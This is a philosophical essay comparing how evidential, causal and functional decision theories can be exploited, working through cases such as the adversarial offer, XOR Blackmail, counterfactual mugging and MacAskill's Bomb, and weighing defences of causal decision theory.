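After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down". The demon will have foreseen this and will correctly guess tails, so the agent gets 44. If the agent said "Up" after both results, the demon would learn nothing and guess at random, and the agent would average 34 after tails. An EDT agent therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, which averages 42.

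Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" after tails because it adds each option's values under the two possible predictions, which gives 34 + 40 = 74 for "Up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "Down". The demon then has to guess at random after heads too. The agent averages 220 after heads and 127 overall.

This isn't exploitation, because nobody can end up with less than zero. An organiser who charged 100 units for entry would get no EDT customers. Weatherson doesn't present the case as an argument against EDT either. If the 400 were replaced with a number below 60, EDT agents would do better, although neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists shouldn't argue from average winnings.

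### Betting against the Yankees

Arntzenius described an earlier case in which an agent must bet on each game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

If the predictor says the bettor will win her bet, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 and betting on the Yankees pays $1. If he says she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet costs $2. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, and she loses an average of $0.70 a game, when she could have gained $0.70 a game on average by always betting on the Yankees.

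According to Wells, Ahmed and Huw Price reply that this argument mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, the agent expects Red Sox bets to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. After he speaks, EDT recommends them, and she rightly expects them to do better. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox always get more.

Wells accepts this reply and adds that CDT has a problem in this case too. Suppose a CDT agent expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose her bet. She concludes that the Yankees will lose, so she switches to the Red Sox, and then switches back by the same reasoning. Like an EDT agent, she would pay a small fee before the series to avoid hearing the prediction.

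The bets are also compulsory. If the agent could refuse, she would whenever the predictor told her she was going to lose, so a predictor who is always right could never tell her that.

### Paying for good news

Extortion gives a clearer example of a voluntary loss. In XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains all this.

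The agent receives the letter. If she pays, her house must be sound and she loses only the $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, though paying does nothing about termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is never wrong:

- An agent who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time, when the house is sound. Her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
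- An agent who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites. Her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The predictor makes an average of $990 from each EDT agent, who could have kept the money by throwing the letter away. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay. As with the adversarial offer, someone has a motive to seek out the victims. In the original version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the victim is an AI system that trades stocks and assigns a probability of only 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. Because the scandal is so unlikely, an honest researcher with the system's source code could nearly always send the message and collect the payment.

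An evidentialist can use Ahmed and Price's reply again, since among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is true only because the predictor never writes to people with sound houses who would refuse to pay. An EDT agent would recognize this before the letter came and would want to commit herself to refusing, because that would save her $990 on average.

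Yudkowsky and Soares add that the usual repairs to EDT don't help. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" says that an agent who notices her own inclinations already has the evidence her choice would provide, but an agent who knows her inclinations perfectly still pays. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because an agent who is sure she will pay still prefers to pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein think they have a better case, because it doesn't need an uncannily accurate predictor. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to free or torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a green flash for freedom or a red flash for torture, and the flash is 90% likely to match the coin. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red as well. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red flash.

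If he doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, the flash he sees might be rigged and uninformative, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and the chance is 86.7% on Isaacs and Levinstein's figures. EDT therefore recommends paying, since a chance of torture 3.3 percentage points lower is easily worth a dollar or two.

But the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who subscribes to a service that predicts them and who would be glad to learn he had once paid it to send false alarms.

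The 86.7% figure depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one minority view, he learns from the flash only that he sees red at least once. Given that fact, paying doesn't change the chance of torture, so EDT wouldn't recommend paying. To avoid this objection, Isaacs and Levinstein make one flash bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 86.7% figure is for this version, and they say all the main views agree on it.

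They accept that an evidential decision theorist who required choices to be ratifiable would probably refuse to pay. They reject that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, as it does in the adversarial offer.

This is the hardest of the cases against EDT to answer. John could simply keep his dollar, and paying it gains him nothing. People who pay have fewer tortures per red flash, but only because they arranged to see more red flashes, so an evidentialist can't say that they do better. Conitzer had earlier constructed a Dutch book against EDT agents in a variant of Sleeping Beauty, where the agent is also unsure which occasion she is in. The Dutch book works whichever of the two usual answers to the puzzle she gives.

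EDT can also cost an agent money because of what the agent expects itself to do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit it, and would be worth −$900, so it takes the $1. An agent that expected to take the $100 would have taken it.

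### When functional decision theory knowingly pays

FDT avoids these losses because it ignores signs that don't depend on the agent's decision procedure. It has odd results of its own because an FDT agent chooses the response that is best to build into its procedure, even if it has already seen that this response will turn out badly.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that it would have paid her $100 after tails. It has landed tails, and she asks for the $100. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because the agent can see that it will get nothing in return. FDT recommends paying. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that would pay averages

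0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Paying remains the better policy if the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers and is right more than 50.5% of the time.

An FDT agent that sees tails loses $100 for certain, though it could have refused to pay. But the predictor loses an average of $4,950 per FDT agent, so she can't make money this way in the long run. The agent's loss is the unlucky outcome of a gamble that favoured it, and a CDT agent would also have accepted that gamble if offered it before the prediction.

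That defence assumes the agent could have gained. In the comments on DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), a reader argues that CDT agents would either commit in advance to paying or end up with less than agents who pay anyway. DiGiovanni agrees that commitments can be useful when they influence what other people do. But an agent that finds itself facing the demand, with no earlier chance to influence anyone, loses $100 by paying. DiGiovanni thinks competition would weed out agents who do this.

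Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more dangerous case, Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has started a program that will publish damaging secrets unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment with probability e, an agent that would refuse loses e × $1,000,000 on average, and an agent that would pay loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900 on average.

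CDT and EDT agents pay, so blackmailers profit from them. The agents' loss isn't voluntary, because they have no free way out once the program is running. Blackmailers gain nothing from FDT agents, who refuse to pay. But in the nine cases in 10,000 where the blackmailer makes a mistake, an FDT agent reads the demand, knows it was sent by mistake, and accepts a loss of $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

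Schwarz reduces the demand to $1 and says that the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but this victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. A reader objected that FDT would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. With a loss of $1,000,000 at stake, that means more than one mistake in a million. Schwarz agrees, but his example only requires a blackmailer who is more reliable than that. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

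MacAskill's Bomb is the most extreme case of this kind. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. Otherwise, she would have left the left-hand box empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box anyway. Agents who would do that nearly always find the box empty and save $100, so theirs is the better policy unless they value their lives at more than $10²⁶.

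In each of these cases, the agent loses by following a policy that saves $1,000, $1 or $100 whenever the predictor is right. A CDT agent would commit to the same policy if it could do so before the prediction. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent should keep to a good policy after seeing that it has turned out badly. Rejecting FDT because of the bomb case is an objection to keeping to the policy, rather than a claim that someone has exploited the agent for money.

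Schwarz's Procreation is different because no earlier self would have made the deal. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 units to him, a miserable one 4 and not existing 0. If q is the probability that his existence depended on FDT's recommendation, then under FDT not having children is worth 10(1 − q), compared with 4 for having them. FDT therefore recommends having children when q is above 60%.

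Some of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is incoherent, because the man's father would have needed the same reason, and so would every earlier generation. Schwarz answers that the man only needs evidence, possibly misleading, that his father faced the same choice. Another reader called the comparison unfair, since an FDT agent in this story faces worse alternatives than a CDT agent. That may be so, but the man already exists, and he could never have made a commitment that influenced his father.

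FDT can also lead a buyer to lose money voluntarily and get nothing in return. A buyer who follows FDT may accept the adversarial offer if the seller predicts his choice from his handwriting. In that case, he would pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel the sale, as a CDT buyer would.

### People who lie about having made a prediction

An honest mugger loses money to FDT agents, but a liar needn't. He can skip the coin toss, say that it landed tails and ask everyone for $100. How confident would an FDT agent have to be in his honesty before it paid? Let q be the proportion of such people who are honest and can predict perfectly. An agent that pays all of them averages

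q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is above zero if q is more than about 2%. An FDT agent that believed one mugger in 20 was honest would therefore pay every one of them.

If that belief is accurate, the agent still gains on average, even though most of the people it meets are cheating it. It loses on average only if it overestimates how many are honest. By Gustafsson's rule, losing to someone who knows more does not show that an agent is irrational. But CDT agents do not need to estimate the mugger's honesty, because they would refuse even if he were telling the truth.

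One of Schwarz's readers gives a more ordinary example. Alice paid Fred $20 to walk her dog. A year later she asks for $9 back. In Schwarz's reconstruction, she says that before paying him she worked out whether he should return the $9 according to FDT, found that he should, and was so amused that she paid him $20 instead of $10.

If Fred follows FDT and believes her, he reasons that if he returns the $9, he will have received $20 and will keep $11, whereas if he refuses, he will have received only $10. So he gives her the $9, even though he has had the $20 for a year. Suppose he thinks her story is true with probability q. Returning the money leaves him with $11 either way, while refusing leaves him with an expected 10q + 20(1 − q) dollars. He should therefore return it only if he is more than 90% sure she is telling the truth.

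EDT recommends keeping the money because Fred knows he received $20, so returning $9 can't be evidence that he received more. CDT also recommends keeping it. A false claim about a past prediction can therefore get money from an FDT agent even after the agent has seen the outcome.

### Unfair demands in bargaining

FDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers, but whether they also resist unfair bargains depends on how likely it is that the other party based the offer on a prediction of their response. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. If the proposer offers $1, a CDT agent accepts. An FDT agent considers whether the proposer would have offered more to someone who rejects $1. If the proposer would have offered such a person $5, then rejecting is worth 5w dollars, where w is the probability that the offer was based on a prediction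 of the agent's response. FDT then recommends rejecting the $1 if w is above 20%. If the proposer makes everyone the same offer, the agent loses a dollar by rejecting it.

DiGiovanni discusses the common suggestion of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. For example, if the responder accepts a $1 offer at most five times in nine, a proposer who tries to keep $9 of $10 averages no more than the $5 she would get from an even split. The policy works well if the proposer knows it and adjusts to it.

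But she may have committed herself to demanding $9 without looking at the responder's policy, because she expects most people to give in. DiGiovanni points out that the responder does much the same by committing to fair demands whatever she does. If each side ignores the other's commitment, they can easily make demands that add up to more than $10 and both get nothing.

DiGiovanni doubts that two FDT agents could count on avoiding this by each reasoning that the other will make the same choice. Agents who accept the same theory can still model a problem differently, notice different evidence or have different expectations about whom they will meet. One agent's decision to ask for a fair share is then weak evidence of what the other will ask for.

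Yudkowsky has suggested a way to soften such conflicts. Each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, that get increasingly worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If the sides disagree about what is fair, they move down their lists until they meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier demand, and both do better than they would with no agreement.

DiGiovanni objects that a player who expects the other to back down may refuse to take part in the procedure. By agreeing, she would make a breakdown less harmful, which might encourage the other player to ask for more. The other player could promise not to do this, but would have to make the promise credible before she decided.

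An FDT agent can also end up accepting an unfair share. If the other player committed to demanding $9 without predicting anyone's response, rejecting the offer can't change her demand, so FDT recommends taking the $1. If she committed because she predicted that agents like this one would give in, FDT recommends rejecting the offer. The agent may be unable to tell which kind of demand it faces.

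## Does being exploitable show that a theory is irrational?

Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all lose money to somebody, so a loss alone can't show that a theory is wrong. An argument against CDT has to say what is special about its losses. Take the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale. The case against his theory goes like this:

1. He cares only about money.
2. He knows the rules and can see that he will end up poorer.
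3. He could keep all his money by refusing to pay and then declining both boxes.
4. Only his decision theory leads him to lose it. His arithmetic is correct and nobody has lied to him.
5. A theory that leads someone like this to lose money he could have kept gives irrational advice.

The first two premises are part of the scenario, so causal decision theorists have to dispute the others. They can blame the seller for giving CDT buyers worse boxes. They can deny that anyone was in a position to save the money, because the buyer on Monday doesn't control the buyer on Tuesday. Or they can accept the whole description and deny that such a loss is a sign of irrationality.

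### Do CDT buyers get an equal opportunity?

Wells answers the "why ain'cha rich?" argument with a variation on Newcomb's problem called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Green nearly always gets $1,000. But Blue wastes $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because agents who know their own eye colour learn nothing about it from their choice.

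Blue is richer because of what the observer put in the box. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor uses a brain scan, and one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers lack. She then rewards that property, much as the observer rewards blue eyes. Wells thinks average winnings are a guide to rationality only if the people being compared don't face systematically different circumstances. This condition is met, for example, when the contents of the box depend on a fair coin.

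An evidentialist can reply that Green already knows he has green eyes, while someone facing Newcomb's problem has to choose without knowing what the scan showed. That difference matters if the question is what to do given one's evidence. But one-boxers still usually have more money in front of them.

The adversarial offer also treats people differently. The seller usually fills both boxes for someone who will decline and only one for someone who will buy. If she is 75% accurate and her mistakes are evenly split, these are the average results of each choice:

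| | With the boxes she fills for people who buy B1 | With the boxes she fills for people who decline |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

A causalist can point out that a CDT agent would make $1.63 on average from the boxes that an EDT agent declines. But the EDT agent's better boxes don't explain why he ends up richer, since he takes nothing from them. The CDT agent could also have ended up with $0 by declining his own boxes, whereas most two-boxers in Newcomb's problem never had a million available to take.

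We can also compare what each person gets with the best he could have got. At least one box always holds $3, so the best choice always gains $2, and someone who declines always falls $2 short of that. Someone who buys B1 falls $3 short three times in four and gets the full $2 otherwise, an average shortfall of $2.25.

The causalist might still say that the $2 is easier to find when both boxes are full. A small change to the offer removes this advantage. When the seller expects no sale, she now tosses a coin and fills only one box, so everyone faces one full box and one empty one. CDT still recommends buying. The buyer's probabilities for money in the two boxes add up to 1, so at least one box has at least an even chance of being full.

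If half of CDT buyers choose each box, B1 is the full box half the time, both for them and for people who decline, so followers of the two theories face the same mixture of boxes. With the same predictive accuracy and pattern of mistakes as before, CDT buyers lose about $0.44 each on average, while EDT followers, who decline, lose nothing.

With this change, the two groups have equal opportunities, which being free to refuse doesn't ensure by itself. An individual buyer can still complain that the money is usually in the box he doesn't pick, but he knew this would probably happen, and he didn't have to buy either box.

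Gallow likewise thinks that causalists can't blame unequal opportunities in the case where an agent pays $60 to exchange one box for the next, because the three boxes always hold $100, nothing and a bill for $100. Schwarz disagrees, because the predictor puts the bill in whichever box she expects a CDT agent to name. But he grants that CDT agents don't, strictly speaking, start with worse options, and an agent that hasn't yet named a box can still avoid both the bill and the fee.

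### Can separate selves excuse the loss?

Gallow prefers another defence, which treats the $60 loss as a tragedy of the commons within one person. Herders who share a pasture can ruin it even if each is rational to add another cow. Similarly, an agent's earlier and later selves can each choose rationally and end up with a bad result, because neither can bind the other.

Gallow adds that evidentialists do worse than causalists in some sequences of choices, such as Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, so they can't fault CDT for doing worse in others. But a causalist who adopts this defence can't use Wells's case against EDT. The same argument would condemn CDT in Gallow's version with no assistant, where a CDT agent pays $60 to change the order of its options even though it could have had the same box for free.

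This defence best fits Spencer's variant of Newcomb Insurance, where the two selves together lose $15 when they could have gained $25 for certain. The two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the earlier self is between 45% and 55% confident that the predictor predicted one-boxing. Below 45%, the earlier self no longer prefers taking two boxes regardless of which bet follows, but together they still lose $15.

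Spencer argues that this doesn't excuse an agent that takes $35 in Room 1 when it could have entered Room 2 and picked up a $40 envelope. Suppose each box in Room 2 is equally likely to hold the $100. CDT then gives these values to the possible pairs of choices:

| | Later self would take box A | Later self would take box B | Later self would take the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self enters Room 1 | $35 | $35 | $35 |
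| Earlier self enters Room 2 | $50 | $50 | $40 |

Both selves accept these figures and both favour Room 2, so no conflict between them could explain the choice of Room 1.

The payment on Monday fails the same test. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Under CDT, refusing to pay and then buying B1 is worth about $0.69 on both days, refusing and then buying neither box is worth $0, and paying is worth −$0.20. Paying is therefore the worst plan on both days.

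Schwarz, though a causalist himself, objects to the separate-selves defence more generally. He argues that a tragedy of the commons can't arise among people who care only about the group's total. An agent's selves are like this, since each wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible.

That seems too quick, because people with the same aim can still work against each other if they have different beliefs. In Spencer's insurance case, the earlier self thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor predicted one-boxing, and the later self thinks the chance is either 90% or 10%. But in the adversarial offer, the buyer can have the same aim and the same beliefs about the boxes on Monday and on Tuesday.

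Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore ask what happens between the two days to justify a change of view. A CDT agent that stops wanting to commit to one box in Newcomb's problem at least has a reason, since it can no longer influence the predictor once she has examined it. EDT agents have a parallel excuse if both boxes are transparent, because a commitment to take one box is evidence that the million is there only until they look. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it would be hypocritical of evidentialists to accept only their own excuse. Neither excuse applies to the buyer, who loses no influence and learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

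Asking for such an event is reasonable, but the event shouldn't be enough to excuse a loss. In Newcomb Coin Toss, an EDT agent pays $2,000 not to see whether a light is on, because if it saw, it would waste $3,000 on a box it could have taken for free. Seeing the light would be an event of the kind Oesterheld and Conitzer ask for. But the agent knows beforehand that it would pay the $3,000 whether the light was on or off, so seeing the light would hardly justify its change of mind.

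### Can any theory be consistent over time?

A causalist may say that no theory keeps an agent's choices fully consistent over time. How true this is depends on what consistency requires. Schwarz distinguishes several principles of consistency and tests two versions of CDT against them. Permissive CDT allows an agent to choose any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, allows only the best of these. An agent may choose a plan if it would be a permissible choice from a list of all the plans.

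| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If an agent may choose a plan as a whole, it may also choose each step as it comes | Holds in ordinary cases, given some further assumptions | Fails |
| If an agent may choose a plan at the start, it may still choose the rest after doing the first part | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each step as it comes | Fails | Fails |

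Schwarz thinks causalists should reject the third principle, because under CDT a plan can look best merely because the agent doesn't expect to carry it out. For example, B1 looks best to a buyer who expects to buy B2.

Best-equilibrium CDT fails the first principle in a version of Newcomb Insurance with a coin. The predictor is never wrong about the agent's choice but can't predict how the coin will land. The only ratifiable plan is to flip the coin to decide which boxes to take and then bet that the predictor was wrong, which averages $75. An agent that makes the decisions one at a time takes one box, bets that the predictor was right and gets $125. Its choices don't match the plan it would have chosen, but they earn it $50 more on average.

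The second principle fails in a case called Two Buttons. An agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and an infallible predictor has forecast both choices. If she predicted that the agent would press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If she predicted anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable plan is to press both. But once the agent has pressed the first button, pressing the second and not pressing it are both ratifiable. Pressing it would pay $10 and not pressing it would pay $12, so best-equilibrium CDT recommends abandoning the plan.

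Neither of these inconsistencies causes an agent to lose money to a bookmaker. Permissive CDT satisfies both principles, but it may allow an agent to take the certain $0.50 loss in Psycho Insurance, as Schwarz concedes. Best-equilibrium CDT avoids that loss. Being consistent in these ways is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding exploitation in that case.

The principles don't rule out the $0.20 payment either. If the buyer can't decide by flipping a coin, he has no ratifiable plan. Paying is always worse than refusing and then declining, declining is worse than buying once he is sure he will decline, and buying either box makes the other look better. The principles apply only to plans he may choose, and there are none, so he satisfies them however much he loses.

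In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow argued that CDT fails even the very weak principle that some plan must be permissible both to choose and to carry out. In the exchange of boxes, no plan that includes paying the $60 is permissible to choose, because naming the final box at the start always leaves the agent $60 better off. Yet CDT requires the agent to pay once it has named a box. Schwarz replied that the agent can't rationally choose any plan here and stays undecided until something other than a choice settles which box it names. But he accepted that CDT appears to fail if we also count plans that an agent may carry out without having chosen them.

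One could also change CDT so that it values present and future acts in the same way. Gerard Rothfus's *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) does this in response to Spencer. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the resulting theory satisfies Spencer's Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms. But consistency may not help the agent. If the theory gives future acts the values that CDT gives present ones, the agent enters Room 2 to take a box and probably ends up with nothing, while the inconsistent agent gets $35.

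EDT can also be inconsistent over time, although Rothfus has proved that it is consistent within a restricted class of problems. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, also by Rothfus, extends the charge of inconsistency to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

*Deference and Decision*, also on Rothfus's PhilPeople page, reports a related conflict between two principles. The first is that an agent should not base its choice on the value of events that its evidence rules out. The second is that an agent should do whatever it knows a better-informed version of itself would do. A theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree cannot satisfy both principles.

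CDT breaks the first of these principles when an infallible seller makes the adversarial offer, because it gives weight to a $2 gain that the buyer knows is impossible. EDT breaks the second in Newcomb's problem, because someone who could see inside the boxes would take both, regardless of what was in them.

These results make it harder to reject CDT merely for being inconsistent over time. They are less useful for defending CDT against the original adversarial offer, which involves only one choice. They also don't show that every inconsistency is equally bad, since some cost the agent nothing and others cost it money it could have kept by doing nothing.

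### What does a Dutch book reveal?

The man in the earlier example is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, his problem is this confusion, not the two cents he loses to a bookmaker. He would be just as confused if there were no bookmakers. The bets reveal the confusion, because he is willing to pay more for two tickets than they are certain to pay him.

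If that is how Dutch books work, the CDT buyer's loss should reveal a fault he would have even if he never met the seller. The obvious candidate is that he values buying a box at −$0.25 on Monday and at $0.50 or more on Tuesday. But a causalist can say that these figures measure different things. The first is how well he will probably do if he turns out to be a buyer. The second is how well he would do by buying a particular box, given what he now believes about its contents. These two quantities also differ in Newcomb's problem, and two-boxers don't consider that difference a fault.

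So the two figures don't contradict each other the way the 51% probabilities do. The fault, if there is one, lies in how he uses them. He trusts his forecast enough on Monday to spend $0.20 on it, but on Tuesday he ignores it, even though it could save him an average of $0.25. According to CDT, the difference is that Tuesday's choice is now his to make. That is a reason to pay attention to what he can influence, but it is much less clear why he should disregard reliable evidence about the box he is about to buy.

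Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and that CDT is one way of maximising it. They think it would be odd to accept Dutch books as support for expected utility but reject them as arguments against CDT. They admit that a causalist could support expected utility on other grounds. A causalist could also accept only Dutch books in which taking a bet is no evidence about whether it will pay. This restriction has some justification, since the tickets in the 51% example meet the condition and the boxes don't. But it also protects CDT from Dutch books in exactly the cases where CDT and EDT disagree.

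### Success as a standard

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes testing decision theories much as pharmacists test drugs. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't affect, and compares the results. The experiments can be thought experiments, in which the experimenter assumes that the agent's beliefs match the real chances.

Whether one-boxing or two-boxing does better in Newcomb's problem depends on what an experimenter varies. If she varies the act while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If she varies the theory that people follow before the prediction, those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene thinks the real disagreement about Newcomb's problem is over which of these to vary, and favours varying theories. False beliefs and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want,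 but it would be strange if rationality could too.

Causalists sometimes reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene rejects this because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If rationality means choosing the most effective act, causalists should accept that rational people end up poorer. But Greene excludes tests that reward or punish people for following a particular theory, such as one in which a demon kills causal decision theorists. The adversarial offer isn't such a test, since its payoffs depend only on the seller's prediction and the buyer's choice.

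Greene's test also gives the right answer in Bluecomb. Changing someone's decision theory doesn't change their eye colour, so theories that recommend taking both boxes do better.

When the experiment varies the theory, people whose theory recommends declining the adversarial offer break even, while people whose theory recommends buying lose $0.25 on average. Varying the act would give a less clear result because, as Greene points out, the agent's beliefs in unstable cases like Death in Damascus keep shifting as he deliberates, so the experimenter has no settled chances to work with. The only clear result from the two experiments therefore favours declining.

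This standard has consequences that many people will reject. Greene accepts that it recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see the million. The same reasoning seems to recommend taking the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case. Schwarz says proponents of FDT use a similar standard, judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. He thinks they are wrong to recommend accepting a disaster for the sake of a good policy. But one can agree with him and still decline the adversarial offer, because declining doesn't require the buyer to accept any loss.

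Success also depends on how we count it. In Isaacs and Levinstein's case of the red flashes, prisoners who pay suffer less torture per flash but no less per prisoner. *EDT and the Ostrich*, a draft of their paper, presents the case as exposing a flaw in the "why ain'cha rich?" defence of EDT. In the adversarial offer, buyers do worse than people who decline, whether we count by sale or by person.

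Weatherson warns that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case in which one does better on average than the other. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. On Greene's view, the rational act in a problem is the one recommended by whichever theory does best in that problem. The adversarial offer would then show that the buyer should decline, but not that any one theory is right everywhere.

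### Are these cases outside the theory's scope?

A causalist could also say that we shouldn't judge a decision theory by such strange scenarios, just as we shouldn't judge a car by how it drives underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they can say little against this view. But they expect it to appeal to few decision theorists, because the adversarial offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They would still want a theory that gives good advice to agents that others can predict, such as computer programs.

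The excuse would also have to cover fairly ordinary situations. Rock-paper-scissors against a friend who usually wins has the same structure as the offer, and CDT recommends playing for money at odds that lose the player $0.20 a game on average. If that game is outside the theory's scope, so are many other contests in which an opponent has learned the player's habits.

The players would then need to know when to stop using CDT and what to use instead. Spencer and Wells try to supply such a rule by proposing to ignore causal expected utility when it can't guide a stable choice. But a causalist who adopts a rule like that has changed the theory and can no longer defend CDT's advice to buy.
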